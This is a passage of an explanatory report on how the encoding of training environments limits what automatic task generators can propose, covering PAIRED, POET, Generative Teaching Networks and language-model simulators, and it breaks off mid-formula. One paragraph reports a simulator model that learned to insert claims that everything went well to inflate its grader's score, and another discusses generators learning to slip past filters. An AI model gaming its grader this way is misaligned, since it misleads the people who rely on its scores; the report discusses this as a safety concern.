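# How the encoding of training environments limits what a task generator can propose

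## Environments, generators and encodings

A training environment is a simulated world in which an AI system learns by trial and error. People can write these worlds by hand, but in a growing number of research systems a second program, the generator, proposes new ones during training. The generator must output each proposal in a format that a computer can turn into a running world. The encoding is this format together with the procedure that converts it into a world. A generator can propose only what its encoding can describe. An encoding can be as small as a list of three numbers or as large as a programming language.

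### Reinforcement learning and its environments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. The agent starts with no information about which actions bring reward and finds out by trying them. The usual aim, as described in Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

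*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library that gives environments a common interface, and it divides an environment into five functions. One produces the starting state. Another turns a state into the observation that the agent receives, which may show only part of the state (a robot's camera does not show the next room). A transition function computes the next state from the current state and the agent's action, a reward function computes the reward, and a terminal function determines whether the episode has ended. The designer also specifies a set of permitted actions.

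Small changes to any of these, including how an episode ends, can alter what the agent learns. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line truly ends the episode, the best policy may leave the car about to crash just past the line, since nothing after it counts. If the race, with the same track and car, stops because time has run out, the training algorithm still estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

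The reward is also part of the environment, just like the walls and the floor. A person or program that writes a whole environment therefore also writes its goal.

### Why researchers generate environments

A central complaint in Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) is that learning in simulation ends when the agent masters the particular set of environments it is given.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on language models in *RLVE*. In one of their environments, the model sorts a list of numbers, and a difficulty setting controls the list's length. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, on a fixed range of difficulties and tracked the share of problems on which repeated attempts earned different rewards. The model can learn only from those problems, because the training algorithm compares the rewards of different attempts at the same problem.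 The share fell to zero and learning stalled when the maximum difficulty was low, while a high maximum kept the share above zero but small, since few of the problems suited the model's current ability. The share stayed highest with a moving range, in which the maximum rose by one whenever the model got at least 90 per cent of the problems right at the top level.

Harder versions of one task help only up to a point, though. Zeng and colleagues also trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, then tested them on 50 held-out environments. All four models did better when trained on larger collections. The gain seems to come from having more kinds of problem rather than more problems, since a single sorting environment can already produce an unlimited supply.

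New kinds of environment are laborious to build by hand. Zeng and colleagues engineered all 400 environments in their suite themselves. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) criticize hand-built simulations in general for taking a lot of labour and covering few scenarios, and their survey treats automatic construction as a research area in its own right.

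Automatic systems mostly work in a loop. The generator proposes some environments, and a filter removes the ones that are broken or useless, such as a maze with no route to the exit. The agent trains in the rest. The system then scores each environment by how much the agent could learn from it, and uses the scores to guide the next round of proposals. The order of the steps varies, and some systems combine two steps into one.

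*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the simplest versions of this loop. With its default settings, the method generates 5,000 random environments and runs the current agent in each. It scores each environment by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate there, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 environments, half from the kept set and half newly generated at random, and the cycle repeats.

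The agent's learnability on an environment is p(1 − p), where p is its success rate there. This score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90 per cent, and is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Rutherford and colleagues justify the formula by treating p as the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from and 1 − p as its room to improve. Impossible environments score zero, so this method has less need of a separate filter to remove them. However, solvable environments that are far too hard for the current agent also score zero.

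The same idea is now used in training language models. *SCALER* (2026) describes a system that replaces an environment with a newly sampled one once its learning signal fades. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a way to search for the settings of a reasoning problem generator where the model has the most to gain.

Researchers who hope to keep such a loop going indefinitely call this open-ended learning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, relative to an observer, if it keeps producing things that the observer cannot yet predict but can learn to predict better by studying the earlier ones.

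A loop will not meet that standard for long if its generator runs out of new things to propose, so an exact definition of what a generator can propose is useful.

### Unsupervised environment design

The standard definition comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). It starts with an environment deliberately left unfinished. The designer might supply a grid, an agent that can walk around it and a reward for reaching a goal, but not specify where the obstacles are. The unspecified parts are the free parameters.

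An ordinary environment is a list ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩ of the actions, the observations, the states, the transition rule, the function that turns states into observations, the reward function and the discount factor. Dennis and colleagues add Θ, the set of possible values of the free parameters, and make the transition rule depend on a value θ from Θ as well as on the state and action. Setting the free parameters of the unfinished environment M to a particular θ gives a complete environment, M_θ.

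In the original definition, θ may change at every time step, so a full setting is a sequence of values. This allows for events such as a gust of wind halfway through an episode. Later work often uses a simpler version, in which a single θ specifies the complete environment for the whole episode. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses this version and, like much of the field, calls the resulting environment a level.

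Unsupervised environment design is then the problem of picking, for the agent as it currently is, which values of θ to train on next. Dennis and colleagues compare three ways of doing it. Domain randomisation picks θ uniformly at random and ignores the agent. A minimax generator looks for the θ on which the agent does worst, and this tends to produce impossible environments, because nothing lowers an agent's reward like a goal behind a solid wall. Their own method, PAIRED (for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the first, the protagonist. The generator earns the difference between their results:

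regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist)

where U_θ is the total discounted reward that an agent collects in M_θ. On an impossible maze both agents get nothing and the generator earns nothing. It does best with environments that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the easiest environment of that sort pays most, so difficulty should rise in steps as the protagonist improves.

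The main experiment used small grid mazes. The generator placed the agent first, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, against 10 per cent for minimax and none for domain randomisation. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other two groups in none.

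These sizeable differences all come from choosing differently within the same Θ. The random generator could also have produced every arrangement of blocks that PAIRED found, but it was very unlikely to. Jiang notes more generally that as the space of possible environments grows, random sampling can become less likely to find the useful ones. But no search could have put a locked door in those mazes, because no value of θ represents a door. The theoretical guarantee is also limited to Θ. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three players reach a suitable equilibrium, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret over the environments in Θ.

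A second experiment in the same work shows that the designer's choice of Θ directly affects the outcome. The agent was a simulated one-legged hopper, and the generator applied extra twisting forces to its joints at each time step. To make minimax training workable, Dennis and colleagues capped those forces at a fraction of the agent's own strength and raised the cap from 0.1 to 1.0 over the first 300 rounds. Once the cap reached full strength, the minimax generator could make the task unsolvable, and the agent's reward went to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED generator had access to the same forces but kept the task feasible, because it got no reward for an unsolvable one. The generated environments could therefore be kept reasonable either by narrowing the range of θ or by using a wide range with a generator that isn't rewarded for unsolvable tasks.

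What the designer fixes and what the generator chooses are much the same across this literature. The designer fixes Θ, the actions and the engine (the simulator that runs every environment, such as a physics simulator or a game). The engine is normally ordinary code, though Li and colleagues also cover environments in which a neural network predicts the next state. The designer usually fixes the reward as well, and the generator picks θ. In the PAIRED mazes, for example, the generator chooses where the goal is but cannot change the rule that the agent is rewarded for reaching it.

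Some generators now vary the reward as well as the surroundings. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind varied the surroundings for a fixed task. Their system also varies the task, giving instructions such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Encodings now range from short lists of numbers to program code. POET's generator changes numbers that describe the terrain under a simulated walker, while OMNI-EPIC's generator is a language model that writes code.

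### A corridor with 704 environments

A toy example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a delivery robot has to drive down a corridor. The generator chooses three things: the length of the corridor, from 5 to 20 metres in whole metres; the number of obstacles, from 0 to 10; and which of four delivery points is the target. The engine spaces the obstacles by a fixed rule, so these three choices settle everything that is open. An encoding of this sort, a fixed list of numbers or options with a permitted range for each, is a parameter space. This one contains

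16 lengths × 11 obstacle counts × 4 targets = 704 environments.

A person could print the list and look at every entry. At a minute each it would take just under twelve hours. Some entries might turn out to be useless (ten obstacles in a five-metre corridor may leave no way through), and a filter could remove them. But the inspector would know, before any training began, that no environment contains a staircase or a person, and that all 704 pay the robot by the one line that the designer wrote:

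`reward = 1 if at_target else 0`

Even when a parameter space is too large to list every environment in it, we can still describe what they all have in common. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to place 25 identical blocks on a ten-by-ten grid, too many to inspect, but each is a grid with 25 blocks on it. Similarly, the sorting environment in *RLVE* has no upper limit on difficulty, but it only produces sorting problems.

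Now let the generator also write the reward line. Suppose the line can read the robot's position, its speed and its contacts with obstacles, and can do nothing else. The corridors are the same 704 as before. The generator might write

`reward = 1 if at_target and contacts == 0 else 0`

which asks for a careful delivery. It might write `reward = speed`, and a robot could then do very well by driving up and down the corridor until time ran out, without delivering anything. Or it might write `reward = contacts`, which pays the robot for hitting things.

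With a limit of 80 characters and the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible reward lines of full length. Most are not valid code, but there are still far more valid ones than a person could read, and each can be combined with any of the 704 corridors. Without the length limit, the list would be endless. Listing every environment is therefore no longer practical. The short description of the environments is also only partly true now, because they still contain no staircases but do not all reward delivery. Even reading a given line would not always show what a robot will learn, since the effect of `reward = speed` also depends on the corridor, the time limit and the training.

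The corridor example is invented and harmless, but it raises two questions that apply to real generators. What does the choice of encoding control? Does widening the encoding remove anything that mattered for safety?

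## What it means for an encoding to be expressive

The corridor robot never encounters a staircase because no combination of length, obstacle count and target describes one. It may also never encounter ten obstacles in a five-metre corridor, but only because a filter removes that corridor each time the generator proposes it. The agent sees no difference between the two cases. But if the generator makes a million proposals, or is rewarded for unusual ones, the filter is more likely to miss a corridor it should remove. The generator still can't propose a staircase, however many proposals it makes or how it is rewarded.

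### What can be described, proposed and kept

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) defines an environmental encoding as a mapping from a list of parameters to an environment. The definition extends to other formats. Let D be the set of descriptions that a format allows, which might be triples of numbers, pieces of Python code or the weights of a neural network. The encoding is a function e that turns each description d in D into a running environment e(d). The range of e is the set of all environments it can produce, and the wider this range, the more expressive the encoding.

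Because the engine is part of e, the range of e depends on the engine as well as on the language of the descriptions. Suppose the corridor generator wrote a Python program instead of making three choices, but the engine ran the program only to obtain a length, an obstacle count and a target. Python can express any computation, and the generator could write infinitely many programs, but the engine could still produce only 704 corridors.

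A generator does not draw evenly from the range. At a given moment it has some probability q(E) of proposing the environment E, and the filter has some probability k(E) of keeping it. The chance that a single proposal puts E in front of the agent is

q(E) × k(E)

which is zero if E lies outside the range, and can be extremely small for environments well inside it.

Wang and colleagues' system evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The encoding determines which courses can exist. The generator makes random changes to courses that some agent already handles well, so new proposals resemble old ones. A filter then drops any course that is too hard or too easy for the current agents and admits only the most novel of the rest. A course may be missing from training for any of these reasons, and a list of the courses used would not show which.

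A small experiment by Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, shows how much proposals can change while the set of possible programs stays the same. They put up to five bugs in a short function that adds four bits and returns whether the total is odd. They then compared single edits proposed by random mutation, as in genetic programming, which evolves programs by trial and selection, with single edits proposed by a language model trained on code changes made by human programmers. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with all five it produced no repair in 100,000 attempts. The language model could still fix all five in one edit. The correct function was a valid program in both cases, but random mutation had almost no chance of proposing it.

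### Hard and soft bounds

Let U be a set of environments that the designer does not want. A hard bound excludes U if no description in D produces a member of U. Under a soft bound, the generator is only unlikely to propose members of U, or the filter is only likely to remove them. Both are designer bounds, meaning limits that follow from the designer's choices, even if the designer was not thinking about U when making them.

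Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is unwanted and that the filter catches 99 per cent of those. The chance that a given proposal is unwanted and gets through is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Over a million independent proposals, one unwanted environment gets through on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 per cent.

| Independent proposals | Average number let through | Chance of at least one |
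|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Every figure in the last two columns would be zero under a hard bound. With a soft bound, the filter would have to catch 99.99 per cent of unwanted environments, instead of 99 per cent, to reduce the 63 per cent figure to 1 per cent.

Whether a million proposals is a lot depends on the system. The method of Rutherford and colleagues generates 11,400 random environments a cycle, so it passes a million in its 88th cycle. Systems that build whole software environments work with smaller numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention one collection of more than 45,000 in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based simulators. With that many proposals and the same error rates, the chance of a leak would be about 4 per cent. The calculation doesn't measure damage, and one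 stray environment among a million may well do nothing to the agent.

The soft bound also assumes that each proposal is a fresh draw, with the same chance of being unwanted and the same chance of slipping past the filter. This assumption fails when the generator is rewarded for finding unusual tasks. An environment that the generator almost never proposes is novel when it turns up, so rewarding novelty raises the probability of the environments whose rarity the soft bound relied on. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives an example from the agent's side. A robot rewarded for reaching new places in a simulated San Francisco would have to learn to climb stairs and cross streets, and also to pick locks.

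Generators also build new proposals from earlier ones. Wang and colleagues mutate earlier courses, and *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) shows its language model earlier tasks as examples for writing the next one. An unwanted environment that gets through can therefore lead to more. If this made unwanted environments get through in groups of 100, without changing their average rate of one per million proposals, the chance of any getting through in a million proposals would drop to about 1 per cent, but 100 would get through when it happened.

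The worst case is a generator that learns what its filter misses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports a version of this problem from training a language model to imitate computer environments, with a second model scoring the output. The trained model began to insert remarks that everything had gone well, which raised its score without making the imitation more accurate. Among other measures, the team based part of the score on fixed rules that such remarks could not influence. If a generator can be rewarded for its filter's mistakes, a 1 per cent miss rate on ordinary proposals is a poor guide to what will get through. Suppose training pushed the unwanted share up to one proposal in 100 and the catch rate down to 90 per cent. The filter would then let through about 1,000 unwanted environments in a million proposals, rather than one.

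A hard bound holds under this pressure because no reward can move a generator outside the range of its encoding. But the bound doesn't exclude bad environments inside the range, like the minimax generator's unsolvable tasks in the hopper experiment. The range also depends on how the engine behaves. If a bug lets a ball pass through a wall, the range includes environments with such walls, whatever the designer intended.

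Soft bounds can weaken even if nobody changes the encoding or the filter. A designer in 2018 who let a generator mutate program code at random could reasonably have assumed that it would never write a working card game. That assumption would no longer be safe if a language model proposed the programs.

### Darwin completeness

The most ambitious standard for expressiveness comes from Clune's paper. Clune argues that general AI might come from an algorithm that learns as much as possible for itself, including its network designs, learning rules and training environments. He considers the environments the least studied of these and probably the hardest.

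Clune's criticism of fixed encodings starts with POET, a system he helped build, which describes an obstacle course with a few numbers. Such a system can produce only the challenges that its numbers and simulator allow. Clune lists doors, tyre swings, swimming, chess and mathematics among the challenges POET could not produce. It also could not produce sound or smell. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) acknowledges that even the obstacle courses could stop getting harder, because gap width and stump height had maximum values.

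Clune makes a similar complaint about self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. The opponents improve, but the environment stays the same. He argues that no amount of virtual football or Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. He has the same reservation about generating new reward functions for a fixed environment, because the agent can still learn only what that environment allows.

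He therefore proposes the term Darwin complete for an encoding that can create any possible learning environment. The name refers to the environments that made biological evolution successful. In theory, such an encoding could reproduce all of them. The name is also modelled on Turing complete, which describes a machine or language that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

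An encoding that can run any computation and use the result as the environment can produce any environment that a computer could simulate. Faldor and colleagues make this argument for Python. They refer to any *computable* environment, which is slightly more careful than any possible one, because if some real process cannot be computed, no program will reproduce it exactly.

The Python programs that could describe only 704 corridors show that Turing completeness isn't enough by itself. The computation has to control the whole environment, including what the agent can observe and do. An encoding that always gives the agent the same wheels and camera is not Darwin complete, however rich the world around it is. Faldor and colleagues' own system falls short in this way because, although their generator could in principle write or install any simulator, in the experiments they had it write code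 for one existing physics simulator, PyBullet.

### Generative Teaching Networks

Clune's own candidate for a Darwin-complete encoding was a neural network, the Generative Teaching Network, rather than program code. This network outputs the data or environment that a second network, the learner, trains on. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal et al., 2019), which Clune co-authored, describes the method in full.

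Training uses two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the generator G takes random noise z and a label y, such as the digit 7, and outputs an image. A fresh learner trains on these images for a fixed number of steps:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ ℓ(G(z_t, y_t), y_t, θ_t)

Here θ_t is the learner's weights after t steps, ℓ is its error on the generated images and α is the step size. (The full update also includes a momentum term.) In the outer loop, the system tests the trained learner on real images. It then works backwards through every step of the learner's training to calculate how a small change in the generator's weights would have altered the test result, and adjusts the generator accordingly. The learner never trains on real images. Each outer round starts with a new learner, with random weights and often a different design, so that the generated data will suit learners in general.

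This procedure rewards the generator based on how well a learner does after training on its images, not on how realistic they look. Clune reports an early test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The generated images looked nothing like digits to a human, but learners trained on them could recognise real digits, and learned about four times faster than learners trained on the real collection.

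In later experiments by Such and colleagues, however, the generated MNIST images were often recognisable as digits, though not realistic. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the generated images were unrecognisable but still sped up learning. So this sort of training can produce material that means nothing to a person, but it doesn't always.

Another experiment compared a generator that produced an endless stream of new images from random noise with versions limited to 4,096 learned inputs. Training on the endless stream gave the worst results. The best results came from the version that learned both the inputs and the exact order in which to present them.

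The claim that such a network can encode any environment rests on the theoretical result that recurrent neural networks, which feed their output back into themselves, are Turing complete. The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no real network has. Such and colleagues demonstrated only image classification and, in an appendix, CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Both are much simpler than the virtual worlds with sound, touch and smell that Clune describes as possible in theory.

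Clune himself worried that these networks might be too expressive. If they can encode every environment, nearly all of those environments are useless, and a search could go on indefinitely without finding anything worth learning. Faldor and colleagues repeat the concern, warning that such a search might produce an endless supply of trivial, redundant or overly complex tasks.

Clune suggested confining all environments to a physics simulator based on the laws of our world, which is a hard bound in this report's terms. He gave three reasons: the search space would be much smaller, the skills learned would be more likely to be relevant to the real world, and people would find them easier to understand. He did not include safety among these reasons, although the same paper discusses the safety of the whole approach in another section.

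### Size, breadth and legibility

The number of environments an encoding can describe is a poor measure of its expressiveness. If the corridor's length can be any real number between 5 and 20 metres instead of a whole number, the encoding describes infinitely many environments, but every one is still a flat corridor with up to ten obstacles. If we return to whole metres and add a single option, a staircase that is either present or absent, the encoding describes only 1,408 environments, but half of them contain a staircase, which none of the infinitely many corridors has.

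Lehman and colleagues also discuss encodings that are universal for only one part of an environment. The encoding in *Enhanced POET* can describe any landscape, and that of Dennis and colleagues can describe any maze, but neither offers an obvious way to add anything else unless a designer extends it by hand. Lehman and colleagues argue that program code is more general, because a program can keep adding new kinds of thing to an existing environment.

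Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, turn this distinction into a classification. They treat an environment as its executable rules, from the available actions to the feedback the agent gets. New goals or starting positions count as more tasks unless the rules also change, which makes a new environment. They therefore class the work of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which generates instructions as well as levels, as adding tasks within a fixed environment. Under other definitions in this field, including that of Dennis and colleagues, each new maze is a separate environment, so environment counts from different papers may not be comparable.

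They also propose a way to tell whether two sets of rules really differ for an agent. Let a set of test policies act in both environments for H steps, record the observations, actions and feedback, and find the policy for which the two distributions of records differ most:

d(E, E′) = max over policies π of D(records from π in E, records from π in E′)

where D is some measure of the distance between distributions. If d is zero, the environments are the same as far as those tests can show, however different their code looks. For instance, `reward = 1 if at_target else 0` and `reward = int(at_target)` are two descriptions of one environment. A count of distinct programs therefore overstates how many environments a generator has produced. The measure has a blind spot too. Two environments that diverge only after step H, or only in response to an action that no test policy takes, will look identical.

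An encoding's breadth also doesn't determine whether a person can understand what it describes. A recurrent network and a Python program can both be universal in the theoretical sense. But a Generative Teaching Network stores its environment in its weights, where no particular number stands for a wall or a reward, while a program usually defines the reward in a line or function that a reader can find. Faldor and colleagues store tasks as programs partly for this reason, and *Code World Model* (2026) describes rules in code as open to inspection, testing and revision.

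Zhang and colleagues also describe some practical advantages. A program can recreate the same environment exactly, and a tester can check automatically that certain conditions always hold, such as that no object passes through a wall. An engineer can also change one rule without changing the rest.

People may still fail to understand readable code. A program may be too long to read, and no general procedure can decide every question about what an arbitrary program will do. But a reader has a reasonable chance of noticing that a ten-line reward function rewards the robot for hitting things. A reader can't inspect a million network weights in the same way, so the main option is to run the environment and watch.

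### Environments that are hard to program

General program code is in principle the widest encoding, since every environment discussed here, including the neural ones, runs on a computer. In practice, a person or a model has to write the program, which can be difficult. A search engine's interface, for example, takes a few lines of code, but its behaviour depends on the contents of the web.

The Qwen Team's alternative is a language model that simulates the environment. From the interaction history and the agent's latest action, it predicts what the real system would return. The team trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions from seven areas, including web search, command-line terminals and phone apps. The description of an environment is mostly ordinary prose. One example describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, where installing a large software package must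 fail halfway through. In terms of the earlier definition, D is a set of written prompts and the model serves as e.

The team argues that generated code is limited to areas where someone can specify the environment as a program, and that their approach gives up exact repeatability for wider coverage. They name search engines and live tool servers as cases where code is impractical. Li and colleagues make much the same distinction in their survey of text-based simulators, recommending code where the rules are fixed and expressible, as in games and tool interfaces, and a language model where the outcome depends on broad knowledge of the world.

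Some evidence suggests that the extra coverage is useful. The Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds for training search agents, each with its own database of invented facts, and the model made up the search results. An agent trained only in these worlds then took a test that requires searching the real web and collecting many facts into a table. Its score for correct entries rose from 34 to 50 out of 100, while the same starting model reached about 46 when trained against a live search engine for the same number of steps. The simulated results left out full answers by design, which pushed the agent to open and read whole pages. The agent's advantage over live training may therefore come more from this control over the results than from the breadth of the encoding.

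Accuracy is much weaker, and it is weakest on search. When another model graded simulated responses against real ones, the best system scored 38 out of 100 on search and 68 on software engineering.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a simulator of this kind can be. The researchers prompted a language model to imitate ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and had an agent play in the imitation. The agent completed 97 per cent of its tasks, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, 3 per cent succeeded. In one case the agent used a "put" command that the real game does not support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and its later responses were consistent with that error. An improved simulator, which uses notes compiled from recordings of the real game and tracks what has changed, raised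 the replay success rate to 85 per cent.

The prompt in that experiment described ALFWorld, but the language model simulated a different and more forgiving household. When a language model is the engine, then, you can't tell from the description exactly which environment the agent will get. There are also very few hard bounds. The Qwen Team's simulator can only produce text, so an agent in it will never see a photograph, but no code rules out anything else. The model's training and instructions can make some things unlikely, which is at most a soft bound.

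Some designs combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues describe environments in which code fixes the actions and their effects, while a language model fills in the web pages, characters and stories. *Code World Model* similarly uses code for the rules of a visual world and a learned video model for the images. Such a system can still have hard bounds on anything the code controls. For example, if the code provides no action for sending a message outside the simulation, the language model's text cannot add one, although that text can still contain anything the model can write.

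## Fixed parameter spaces and their limits

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) generates environments that are much easier to describe precisely than a household or a search engine simulated by a language model. Each is an obstacle course for a simulated walker, and at most eight numbers and a random seed determine it completely. The encoding is so small that we can trace each omission to a particular design choice.

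### The numbers behind an obstacle course

The courses are two-dimensional and seen from the side. A walker with a hull and two legs tries to cross from left to right. The encoding covers five features of the ground. Stump height, gap width and step height each take two numbers, the ends of a range, and the engine picks the size of every individual stump, gap or staircase at random from that range. The number of steps and the surface roughness take one number each. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* gives these settings:

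| Feature | Value when first switched on | Size of later changes | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Surface roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10.0 |

The seed fixes the random choices, so the same description always rebuilds the same course. In the main experiments, the researchers left out stairs, which reduced the description to five numbers and a seed. They called a course extremely challenging if its stump height reached 2.4, its gap width reached 6.0 and its roughness reached 4.5. In the standard hard version of this walking task, these values are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0.

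Everything else is the same in every course. The walker has four motors, one for each hip and knee. It receives 24 readings, ten of them from distance sensors and the rest about its own body. At each time step it earns

reward = 130 × forward movement − 5 × change in hull angle − 0.00035 × motor effort

unless it falls, which costs 100 points. The episode ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or runs out of time after 2,000 steps. A course counts as solved if the walker gets to the end with a total of at least 230.

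### How POET adds a course

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained neural network that controls the walker. It keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of one course and one agent, and adds new pairs as it runs.

1. A course becomes eligible to reproduce once its own agent scores at least 200 on it.
2. POET copies randomly chosen eligible courses, changes some or all of their numbers by the amounts in the table and gives each copy a new seed. It makes up to 512 of these children in a round, and each child inherits a copy of its parent's agent.
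3. The inherited agent tries the child course. POET discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
4. POET ranks the remaining children by novelty, meaning how far their numbers are from those of earlier courses.
5. Starting with the most novel child, POET tries out all the current agents on it, along with a slightly tuned copy of each, and assigns it the best one. It then applies the 50-to-300 test again, because a course that was hard for the parent's agent may be easy for another.
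6. The children that pass join the list until the round's quota is full. If the list is then too long, the oldest pairs leave it.

According to one passage in the paper, POET admits the lowest-scoring children when too many pass the test. In the pseudocode and the summary by Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) in *POET*, it ranks them by novelty instead.

Between these rounds, every agent trains on its own course with evolution strategies, a method that tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and shifts the network's weights towards the copies that scored well. POET also regularly tests agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent if another one does better there.

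With these transfers switched off, POET solved no extremely challenging courses. In one run with transfers, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of that agent was trained on a child course with small stumps, where it had to stand up and jump. After the upright agent transferred back to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, while the crouching agent never got past 309 with the same amount of training.

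The same training method could not solve the hard courses by itself either. The researchers took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps, and trained new agents from scratch five times on each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far short of the 230 that counts as solving a course. Many of the agents had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. POET was therefore good at finding difficult courses within its encoding and training agents to solve them.

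### What no run could produce

Doors, swimming and chess, all on Clune's list of challenges that POET could not produce, are missing for different reasons.

| What POET cannot generate | What rules it out |
|---|---|
| A gap wider than 10 units | The permitted range |
| A door or a moving platform | The list of features, which has no number for either |
| Swimming | The engine, which simulates solid ground but no water |
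| A path that turns a corner | The engine, which has only two dimensions |
| A task that depends on sound or colour | The observations, which cover only distances and the walker's own body |
| Picking something up | The actions, which only move hips and knees |
| Walking back to the start | The reward, which pays for forward movement |
| A journey of 10,000 steps | The rule that ends an episode after 2,000 |
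| Chess | All of the above except the gap limit and the time limit |

These are all hard bounds, but some would be fairly easy to remove. A designer who wanted swimming could add water to the engine and a number for its depth to the encoding, and the existing reward function would already reward the walker for getting across. Adding chess would require new rules, observations, actions and rewards, which would leave little of the original environment.

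The walker's body also limits which courses can be solved, even within the permitted parameter ranges. The encoding can describe a course full of gaps ten units wide, but if the walker can't jump that far, no agent will ever solve the course. Progress could therefore stop before any parameter reached its maximum. POET's developers pointed out that the body is a limit and suggested letting it evolve too.

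Leaving a feature out of the encoding can also affect what agents learn. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained agents on courses from the five-number version of POET's encoding, which has no stairs. Their method, ACCEL, makes small edits to earlier courses and keeps those where it estimates the agent has the most room to improve. The trained agents succeeded in 73 per cent of tests on rough ground, 61 per cent on gaps and 44 per cent on stumps, but only 12 per cent on stairs. Stairs may be harder for this walker, so the missing training need not explain the whole difference.

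### Novelty along named dimensions

A less visible limit comes from the way POET decides which courses are new. It writes each course as a vector v, the list of numbers in its description, and calculates

novelty(v) = average distance from v to its 5 nearest neighbours

among all the courses it has ever admitted. So the numbers that generate a course are also the numbers that POET uses to judge whether the course is different.

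POET used one short list of hand-picked features both to encode courses and to compare them. Wang and colleagues separate these two roles in *Enhanced POET*. The encoding determines only which courses can exist. Which courses count as different depends on the environment characterization, the set of features the system uses to compare them.

As a result, POET's novelty score only measures differences that the designer has named. Two courses with the same parameter values but different seeds are at distance zero, even if only one puts a wide gap right in front of a tall stump. Yet a course with nine-unit gaps counts as different from one with eight-unit gaps, even if the walker can't cross either. If the designer had let the engine scatter patches of ice according to the seed, icy courses would exist, but the novelty score would not favour them, because ice would not appear in the vector.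 Widening an encoding may therefore do little if the characterization stays the same.

Novelty of this kind must also run out, because the vectors have a limited range. For any distance r, however small, the permitted vectors can be divided into N cells so small that any two vectors in the same cell are within r of each other. Once a cell contains five earlier courses, a new course in that cell can't have a novelty above r, so at most 5N courses in the whole run can exceed r. POET can keep admitting courses after that, since it ranks the children and sets no minimum novelty, but each new course will be close to several old ones.

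Parker-Holder and colleagues add that the novelty score explicitly pushes POET's numbers towards high values. ACCEL has no such score, yet they report that it produced courses of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5 per cent of the simulated time steps. The comparison isn't perfect, because POET trains a specialist for each course while ACCEL trains one agent for all of them. When Parker-Holder and colleagues rebuilt six of POET's hardest solved courses, the ACCEL agents rarely succeeded, although nine of the ten training runs produced an agent that solved at least one of the six at least once. ACCEL searches the same space with much less simulation, but it can't propose a course with a door either, because the space doesn't include doors.

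### Letting a network draw the ground

Enhanced POET replaces the hand-picked numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position x and outputs the ground height y. The engine draws the whole landscape by querying the network at one position after another.

A CPPN typically starts with no hidden nodes between its input and output, so it may compute no more than

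y = wx + b

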